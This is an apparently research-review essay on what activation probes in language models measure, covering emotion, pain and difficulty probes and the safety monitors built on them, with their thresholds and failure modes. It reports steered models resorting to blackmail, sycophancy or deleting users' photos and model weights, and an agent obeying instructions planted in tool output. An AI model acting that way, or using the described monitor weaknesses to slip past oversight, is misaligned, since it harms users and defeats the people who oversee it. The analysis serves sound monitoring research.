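The choice of label matters most when the distribution of the data changes. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, Llama's predictions took about 300 more numbers to settle. An ideal observer that assumed a single fixed distribution would base its estimates on the whole list. At that point it would estimate a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196, rather than the current values of 700 and 100.

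Immediately after the distribution switches, its new mean, the average of the list and the mean of the model's predictions all differ. A probe for the model's belief should use the model's predictions as labels, because with other labels a correct reading of an outdated belief would count as an error. When the distribution switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to later switches. Its activations may therefore also reflect how soon it predicts the next switch, which a probe for the mean and standard deviation would miss.

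## Can intensity be told apart from presence?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers can measure confidence because confidence is itself a probability. If we train the same kind of probe to separate frightened text from calm text, its score could reflect how strong the fear is, how certain it is that there is any fear, or how many words related to fear the text contains. These usually rise together, but they can come apart:

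| Text | Strength of fear | Certainty that there is fear | Words related to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm slightly nervous about the dentist." | Low | High | One |
| "He read the letter, went white and bolted the door." | High | Moderate | None |
| "The film was all knives and screaming, and I was bored." | None | Low | Two |

As with temperatures, graded labels alone don't separate intensity from presence. If half the texts in a dataset are calm (grade 0) and the rest are spread evenly over grades 1 to 5, a feature that registers only whether fear is present can predict the grades with an R² of 0.69, even though it explains none of the variance among the texts that express fear.

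Several tests can separate the three readings:

- Change one amount in a fixed sentence, such as the dose of a drug. The other words stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the score.
- Keep the related words but remove the state, as in a description of a wound that doesn't hurt.
- Describe the state at several strengths without naming it.
- Compare only cases where the state is beyond doubt. If the score still rises with strength, it isn't measuring only certainty.

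The third test addresses Keeman's (2026) objection in *Whether, Not Which* that studies of emotion in language models used texts with words such as "devastated", which a model could detect without registering the emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides texts without such words at two strengths set by a clinical psychologist, but does not run the test. The stronger text about rage might describe a betrayal with irreversible consequences, while the weaker one makes the event less severe, more distant in time or ambiguous. Ambiguity is a poor way to weaken an emotion for this test because it also makes it less certain that the emotion is present.

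### Emotion vectors and rising doses

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the first test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first built vectors for 171 emotions, using a method that Hollowell (2026) later repeated on Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Claude wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, under instructions not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, averaged again over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues. The stories were labelled by emotion, but not by its intensity.

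Sofroniew and colleagues then changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and wanted more. The activation of emotion vectors changed with the dose before Claude began its reply. Steering along these vectors also changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail or sycophancy in tests.

The researchers call these representations "functional emotions", which doesn't mean that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with research on biological emotion and considers the evidence mixed even on whether the representations function like emotions. They change Claude's output, but they don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

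In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the dose test on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness, each built from the difference between the average activations for two sets of stories. They varied Tylenol from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, ibuprofen from 100 to 19,200 mg and cough syrup from 100 to 900 ml, and, as a control, the number of steps a user had walked from 1,000 to 9,000. In each model, readings on the two vectors with the strongest response rose with the doses but barely changed with the steps, so larger numbers alone don't explain the rise.

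However, Scherbakov and colleagues chose those two vectors by their average rise across the three drugs minus their rise for steps. Some of the 1,036 candidates would do well on this measure by chance, and the comparison was with only one random direction per model. Choosing the vectors on one drug and testing them on another would be fairer. The selection used only the lowest and highest doses, though, so it doesn't guarantee a steady rise in between.

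Even a real rise in the score could reflect greater certainty that danger is present rather than greater danger. A yes-or-no feature for "this person is in danger" would also become more active as a Tylenol dose rose from one gram, which is ordinary, to nine grams, which is an overdose. A better test would use only doses that are unsafe for everyone, such as the upper part of the ibuprofen range, and check whether the score keeps rising.

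### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, from calm to agitated. People have rated thousands of words on both scales, which gives researchers graded labels. Arousal is closer to intensity than valence is, and it is harder to find in activations.

Sofroniew et al. and Hollowell each compared the first two principal components of their emotion vectors with human ratings of 45 emotions. Both found that the first component correlated with valence and the second with arousal, but Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated. In Gemma, the correlation between arousal and the second component changed sign several times before layer 27, and the match disappeared when Hollowell recomputed the components from the 45 emotions alone.

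Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, fitted axes for valence and arousal directly. They built vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts, asked the model to rate each emotion's name for valence and arousal, and used ridge regression to predict these ratings from the vectors' principal components. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. High correlations are easy to obtain with only 27 emotions, so a better test is whether the axes predict human ratings of 44,728 other words.

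| Source of the axes | Ratings | Correlation, valence | Correlation, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | 45 emotions | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, input embeddings only | 45 emotions | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ridge regression | 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.23 means the arousal axis explains only about 5% of the variance in people's ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on a situation, which a single word doesn't provide. Hollowell's results fit this explanation, because arousal is nearly absent from Gemma's input embeddings but present after the layers have processed whole stories.

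The length of an emotion vector isn't a good measure of intensity either. Words that differ mostly in degree have vectors that point in similar directions. "Terrified" and "afraid", for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.933, so if length encoded intensity, the vector for "terrified" should be a longer version of the one for "afraid". But across Hollowell's 171 emotions, length correlated at 0.41 with valence and only 0.24 with how extreme an emotion's arousal was.

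Sun and colleagues report that the 27 emotions form a circle in the plane of valence and arousal, as in a psychological model of emotion. They measure this by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of the distances. This ratio was 4.1 for Llama, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is reasonable in Llama but weak in the Qwen models. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) had to add a training loss to make a language model arrange emotions in a circle.

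Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions formed a V. They trained a classifier on each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. On the resulting map, neutral text was at the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. A V is expected if arousal rises with the strength of a feeling, whether pleasant or not. The map matched human ratings better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average for neutral text and didn't plot it as a point, which may partly explain why they saw no V.

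Choi and Weber also measured how far each activation was from the boundary between two emotions. They used this distance as a measure of confidence, because activations for texts that the model had misclassified were closer to the boundary. Probabilities based on the distances predicted whether the model had classified a text correctly, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma and 0.87 for Mistral. But intense emotions may be easier to classify, so the distance could reflect both confidence and intensity.

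### The pain axis

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Half of their 200 main sentences describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls for fear, negative emotion, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral content. Each sentence ends with "I feel:". They took the difference between the average activations of the two halves, then removed the main directions of variation among the controls. On held-out sentences, this direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00.

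Additional sentences helped narrow down what the direction measures. Sentences about pain scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean of the main dataset. Those about painless injuries scored between −0.4 and +0.3, so mentioning an injury isn't enough for a high score. Intensely positive experiences also scored lower than pain in every model, so general excitement isn't enough either. But the dataset doesn't grade pain by severity, so these results don't show that severe pain scores higher than mild pain.

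The conversation scores are a stronger reason not to treat the direction as a scale of how much pain a text describes. Conversations in which a user reported physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, averaged −1.43, the lowest of 21 types of conversation and below casual chat. Harm aimed at the model, including insults and gaslighting, averaged +0.43. Tagliabue and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model, but add that it could instead represent the pain of whoever is about to speak. They don't claim to settle whether language models can suffer.

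How distinct pain looks from other unpleasant states depends on how the directions are built. When Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted controls that included fear, the pain direction's cosine with fear was 0.12. It was 0.58 when they built both directions by subtracting neutral sentences. Some of what pain shares with other emotions may be intensity. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the pain direction in Llama-3.1-8B has a cosine of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. The sentences for these three emotions had the same first-person form, so neither that form nor unpleasantness explains why joy overlaps with pain more than calm does.

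### How much comes from related words?

Barenholtz repeated the emotion and pain tests with averaged static word embeddings. These averages separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, not far below the language models. They were much worse at separating pain from intensely positive experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71.

For emotions, Barenholtz used stories that another researcher had generated under Sofroniew and colleagues' ban on naming the emotion. Averaged word vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. The static vector for the emotion's name alone scored 0.75 to 0.80. The ban removes the word "desperate" but leaves words about arrests, lost jobs and failed marriages that often appear near it.

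Language models do more than add up related words, however. Tagliabue and colleagues found that in language models, harm aimed at the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than a user's suffering. In four sets of static word embeddings, the difference ranged from −0.44 to +0.30. Hollowell found that even when a document contained an emotion's name, that emotion's vector peaked on the name only 6.1% of the time. At least 52% of the vectors typically peaked on tokens with no concept of their own, so the highest score in a document doesn't reliably show where the emotion is strongest.

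Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors can't test graded scenarios such as the Tylenol prompts. If we replace one number in a text of $n$ words, the average changes by

$$\frac{v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}}{n}$$

where $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ are the vectors for the two numbers. The change doesn't depend on whether the number counts milligrams or steps, except through the length of the text. The Tylenol prompt has 26 words and the steps prompt 24, so any direction would respond almost equally to both. If a language model's score rises only for the drug, the model must have combined the number with what it counts. It may still have learned to do so from texts in which large doses appear near words such as "overdose".

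### Steering with increasing strength

Researchers also add more and more of a vector to the activations and look for a graded response. A smooth response is weaker evidence of intensity than it seems. Suppose a yes-or-no feature affects whether the model writes a frightened sentence, and each step raises the log-odds of a frightened sentence by 1. Starting from log-odds of −3, the share of frightened sentences would rise from about 5% to 12%, 27% and then 50%, even if every frightened sentence expressed the same amount of fear.

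Sun and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scoring how pleasant and how aroused the generated text was. Steering along the valence axis moved the average valence by up to 0.75 points in either direction on a five-point scale. Steering towards higher arousal raised arousal by 0.50, but steering towards positive valence also raised it by 0.49. People also tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing, so valence and arousal are hard to control separately. An average over many responses still can't show whether each response became more intense or more responses became emotional.

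In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), increasing the strength of a gratitude vector or a lack-of-control vector steadily shifted the answers to a question checking whether the feeling had taken hold. At the highest strength, only 72% of the answers for gratitude and 77% for lack of control were still usable.

Steering along the pain direction changed the kind of distress as well as its amount. At low strengths, models wrote about feeling trapped or suffocated. At higher ones, they called themselves worthless, and eventually they repeated themselves or produced nonsense. Some models broke down in this way at a strength of +1, others only at +2 or +3. For a separate task, Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they had experiences. With pain steering, these models chose buttons that deleted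 a user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering. They did so even when the button offered no relief, so the researchers think steering disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it motivates escape from pain.

Asking a model to rate its own state doesn't provide a simple label for intensity either. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that a model's numerical ratings mostly matched probe scores taken after the rating question, not before it. Steering along the probes' directions changed the ratings, so the ratings depend on those directions, but asking the question also changes the state it is meant to measure.

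### Probes with graded labels

Star ratings are a convenient label for the strength of sentiment. Scherbakov and colleagues built a direction in Qwen3-8B from the difference between one-star and five-star Amazon reviews, then used it to score reviews with one, two, four and five stars. The average scores of the four groups were in the right order at every layer. But a yes-or-no feature could also produce this order if, say, 10% of two-star reviews and 90% of four-star reviews counted as positive. The scores of individual reviews would distinguish a graded feature from a yes-or-no one, because a yes-or-no feature would produce two clusters.

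Problem difficulty is an easier case because every problem has some difficulty, so a probe can't succeed by detecting whether it is present. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a linear regression on numerical difficulty scores. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the best probes reached a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics and 0.81 for programming problems. For school arithmetic, where the labels came from language models' performance, the best correlation was 0.58.

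These probes could still rely on the type of problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) therefore holds out whole tasks when it tests ridge probes for difficulty, and compares the probes with predictions from surface features. Difficulty for a model can also differ from difficulty for students. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the more a model reasoned before answering, the less the difficulty predicted for it matched the difficulty for students.

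The same approach could work for severity of harm, but probes for harm are often trained only on yes-or-no labels. The probe in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), for example, is a logistic classifier that reads the last token of a prompt. Such labels don't distinguish a plan to poison one person from a plan to poison a thousand, since both are labeled harmful.

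## What does this imply for monitoring AI systems?

AI developers have mostly trained the probes that monitor their models on yes-or-no labels for harm. In their papers from 2025 and 2026, a high score therefore means that harm is likely, not that it would be severe, even where the researchers could have trained on graded ratings.

### How an activation monitor works

As a model reads a user's message or writes its reply, an activation monitor uses a probe to turn the model's activations into a score, either for each token or for the whole exchange. The operator sets a threshold in advance. When a score crosses it, the operator can stop the reply, run a stronger check or ask a person to review it. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises an alarm the first time a running signal crosses a fixed threshold.

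Probes suit monitoring because they use activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A developer can therefore run a probe on every exchange and reserve checks that need more computation for the few exchanges that look suspicious.

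### What current monitors measure

Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too, and the system combines their log-odds:

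$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The system increases compute use by roughly 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The training labels recorded whether an exchange contained harmful content. For the probe, the researchers replaced these labels with probabilities from a larger classifier, which made little difference to the probe's performance. A label of 0.6 means the classifier was unsure whether the exchange was harmful; it doesn't measure how harmful the exchange was. The researchers did grade harm in their tests, scoring each reply by how many points it covered on a list of harmful details. But they used these scores only to decide whether a reply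 counted as harmful, which it did if it reached half the score of an unprotected model.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, again with yes-or-no labels. Its cascade has two thresholds. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was wide. When choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

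The target closest to an amount is the stakes of a conversation, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to find conversations in which a lot could go wrong, such as those about medical emergencies or large investments. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. The researchers then discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and labelled the rest "high" or "low", which made the labels cleaner but turned a graded target into a binary one.

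McKenzie and colleagues' best probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on six outside datasets. With false alarms limited to 1% of the cases that weren't high-stakes, it detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. If 1% of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would detect 430 of them and raise 990 false alarms. The researchers therefore recommend using it as a first filter.

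Some probe scores have names that suggest an amount, but the probes' labels don't support one. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) computes a "harmfulness score" with a difference-of-means probe for harmful and harmless prompts. Its threshold is two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, so the score mainly measures how much a prompt differs from ordinary ones. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) derives a "safety score" for AI agents' actions from yes-or-no labels. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also trains on yes-or-no labels, but acknowledges that real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores.

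### What graded targets would change

**Ranking cases for review.** Reviewers rarely have time to read every flagged exchange, so the order matters. Suppose one request has a 90% chance of harming one person and another has a 5% chance of harming a thousand. A good harm classifier would rank the first higher, but the expected number of people harmed is 0.9 for the first and 50 for the second, so a reviewer should probably start with the second. Ranking this way requires separate estimates of likelihood and severity. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the two on separate seven-point scales for chatbot advice, and ratings like these could serve as training data for two probes.

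An operator could set several thresholds on a probe's severity reading, for example logging an exchange at 4, running a stronger check at 6 and calling a person at 8. The gaps between thresholds have to be wide compared with the probe's error. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an exchange with a true severity of 5 will get a reading outside the band from 4 to 6 about 32% of the time.

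These thresholds serve a different purpose from the two in Gemini's cascade, where a middling score means that the classification is uncertain. On a severity scale, a middling score can mean that the case is moderate, with little uncertainty, so a second check would be unnecessary. Uncertain readings, which do need a second check, can fall anywhere on the scale. A graded monitor therefore also needs an estimate of its own error, such as the spread of a binned probe's probabilities.

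A conversation can become dangerous gradually. Suppose the true severity rises by half a point per turn, from 2 to 6.5 over ten turns, and stays below the alarm threshold of 7. If the probe's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, a straight line fitted to the ten readings has a slope with a standard error of 0.11 points per turn, so the rise is easy to detect. An error that is the same on every turn, perhaps caused by the topic, doesn't affect the slope.

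Existing monitors combine successive scores, though mainly to suppress brief spikes. *AERIC* (2026) keeps a running average within each reply, weighting the newest score 30% and the previous average 70%. This would reduce the standard deviation of independent errors from 1 to 0.42, but it would also delay detection. If severity jumped from 4 to 9, the average would not pass 7 until the third reading at 9, so an alarm set at 7 would miss a danger that lasted for only one reading.

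A rising score from a yes-or-no probe is harder to interpret, because the log-odds can rise when later turns confirm a danger that early turns hinted at, even if the danger hasn't grown. Position can also produce a pattern by itself. Subhnil and colleagues tried to find the step at which a model's solution to a math problem became unrecoverable, and no single probe they tested beat a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length. A trend monitor should have to beat the same kind of rule.

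### An alarm on 100,000 exchanges

Suppose a monitor uses a probe to rate severity on a scale from 1 to 10 and raises an alarm for any reading above 7. Of 100,000 exchanges, 1,000 have a severity of 9 and the rest have a severity of 4. The probe's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor misses a severe case only if the reading is at least two points too low, which happens 2.3% of the time, so it catches 977 of the 1,000. It also raises 134 false alarms, because 0.135% of the 99,000 milder cases get readings more than three points too high.

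The first row of the table shows this case, and the others change one or two of the assumptions:

| Average reading at severity 9 | Standard deviation of error | Alarm at | Severe cases caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 977 | 134 | 0.9998 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 7 | 691 | 134 | 0.993 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 977 | 6,614 | 0.993 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 841 | 6,614 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the probe compresses the top of the scale, so cases of severity 9 score 7.5 on average. The monitor misses 309 severe cases instead of 23, although AUROC falls by less than 0.01. Lowering the alarm threshold to 5.5 catches the lost cases, but only about one in eight alarms is correct.

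Compression of this size can occur even with an ordinary encoding. When a least-squares probe predicts the labels with an R² of 0.7, the best-fitting line through its readings, plotted against the true values, has a slope of 0.7. If the average severity is 4, a severity of 9 corresponds to a reading of 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.5 on that line. So an ordinary regression probe with a good R² can miss nearly a third of the severe cases if the threshold is chosen on the original scale.

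The last row may be closer to what current labels allow. When McKenzie and colleagues rated some of the texts themselves, their scores differed from GPT-4o's by 1.6 points on average, and from one another's by 1.7. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 would also give an average difference of 1.6. Training on many examples can average out some of this disagreement. But the texts had already passed a filter meant to remove ambiguous ones, so disagreement is probably greater on ordinary traffic.

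The table also assumes one reading per exchange. If the monitor took 20 readings of each exchange and any one could set off the alarm, the 134 false alarms in the first row would become about 2,640, provided the errors were independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the same effect for a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per reading. The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten independent readings and 64% over twenty.

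### How graded readings fail

A probe's probability estimates how likely a text is to be high-stakes, not how high the stakes are. McKenzie and colleagues treated it as a rating when they compared their probe's probabilities with GPT-4o's ratings, found them mostly too low, and concluded that the probe underestimates the stakes. The training data also had no texts rated 4 to 7, so nothing in it determines what a score in the middle should mean.

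Threshold classifiers compress the extremes of a scale, and so do linear probes when the encoding is a half circle. If the encoding is a full circle, no single threshold on a linear probe's output can isolate one end of the scale, and more training data won't help unless the researcher also changes the probe.

**Values outside the training range.** The worst cases are the rarest, so the probe's training data may contain none of them. A binned probe whose top bin is centred on 8 can't output more than 8, so it would never trigger an alarm set at 8.5. A linear probe can output higher values, but their accuracy depends on the model encoding them along the same direction. Probes for dates in Llama-2 made errors several times as large beyond the training range as in gaps within it.

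Changes in wording can mislead a probe. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its answer when they deleted the word "emergency". Words such as "minor" lowered its scores for some serious cases. A severity probe could make both mistakes, and its wrong scores may look plausible on a graded scale.

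A change in writing style can also move the best threshold while leaving the ranking mostly intact. When Mishra and colleagues tested their probes for medical errors on four writing styles, the best threshold for one language model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. Training on a mixture of styles recovered about 0.06 of the AUROC that the probes had lost on unfamiliar styles.

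A monitor has to combine readings from many tokens, and a method that works on short texts can fail on long ones. In the Gemini study, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. A probe that took the highest score from each of its 20 parts missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

The same thing would happen to a severity scale. If 1% of a text has severity 9 and the rest has severity 4, the average is only 4.05. But the highest of 1,000 independent readings around 4 is about 7.2 on average, which is enough to set off an alarm at 7 when nothing is wrong. The Gemini researchers got better results by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. Their probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

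### A test where the truth is known

People can disagree about how severe a request is, but a sum like 327 + 471 has one correct answer. Sun and colleagues used probes to read the first digit of Gemma 2 2B's sums, and also tested whether such probes can detect a mistake before the model writes it. They used 800 additions, half of which the model got wrong. Some detectors used one probe to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct first digit, then flagged a mistake if the two predictions differed. Others directly predicted whether the model would be right.

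Most detectors were over 90% accurate in the later layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also checked whether the probes were doing the additions themselves. At layer 5, probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, but they could predict the first digit of the correct answer well only in much later layers. The probes couldn't reliably work out that digit from the two numbers alone, so the model must compute part of the result, even when it goes on to write the wrong answer.

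Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on individual steps of word problems. In a set of 685 steps, the best detector flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong. When the researchers asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors. Under most wordings of the request, it kept all 22 correct answers that the detector had flagged by mistake.

The detector was right about 89% of the steps it flagged, but that rate depends on how common errors are. The set was roughly half right and half wrong, which would mean the detector found about half of the errors and flagged about 6% of the correct steps. If only 2% of steps were wrong, a detector with the same rates would raise about 100 true alarms and 630 false ones in 10,000 steps. It may have missed some errors because it was trained only on the first digit, and a sum can also go wrong in later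 digits.

The study tests whether an error is present, not how large it is. Its detectors would be hard to adapt to measure size because the model represents digits on a circle. Suppose the correct answer is 912 and the model is about to write 212. The first digits differ by seven, but 9 and 2 are only three steps apart on a ring of ten digits. The angle between the two readings is therefore good evidence of an error but a poor measure of its size.

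### Checks before relying on a graded monitor

Gao's tests show that a monitor can rank examples well and still be an unreliable alarm. One test used an AI agent that read instructions planted in a tool's output, with ten attempts at each task. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, raised them in 18.7% and 20.0%. A monitor with a lower AUROC can also be a better alarm. In a test on predicting refusals, changing the training objective lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detections from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms.

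These results and the failures above suggest the following checks:

1. **Collect graded labels for the quantity itself.** Have at least two people rate a sample independently, and include enough cases at the top of the scale to measure the error there. If raters differ by two points, a difference of half a point between readings means little.
2. **Plot the readings against the true grades, using only cases where the property is present.** *Neural Transparency* (2025) does something similar for scores of a chatbot's character traits, with five system prompts at each of five intended strengths. The plot should show steady steps up to the highest grade, not two clusters or a plateau.
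3. **Change the amount and the wording separately.** Readings should follow a change in dose or in the number of people at risk, and should stay the same when only the style or length changes.
4. **Leave out the highest grade and retrain.** If the new probe reads those cases as no worse than the next grade down, the operator shouldn't trust it on anything more severe than its training examples.
5. **Compare the probe with a monitor that reads the same text.** Gao gives both monitors the same conversation up to the same point. If the text monitor does as well, the probe may still be cheaper, but it adds no accuracy.
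6. **Set the threshold on enough separate harmless conversations.** If 5% of harmless conversations would set off the alarm, the chance that none of 59 does is just under 5%. So it takes at least 59 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Twenty turns of one conversation don't count as twenty conversations.
7. **Test the fixed threshold on new traffic, broken down by source.** In Gao's agent test, a text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Count severe cases caught and reviews required, and repeat the test whenever the model or its users change.
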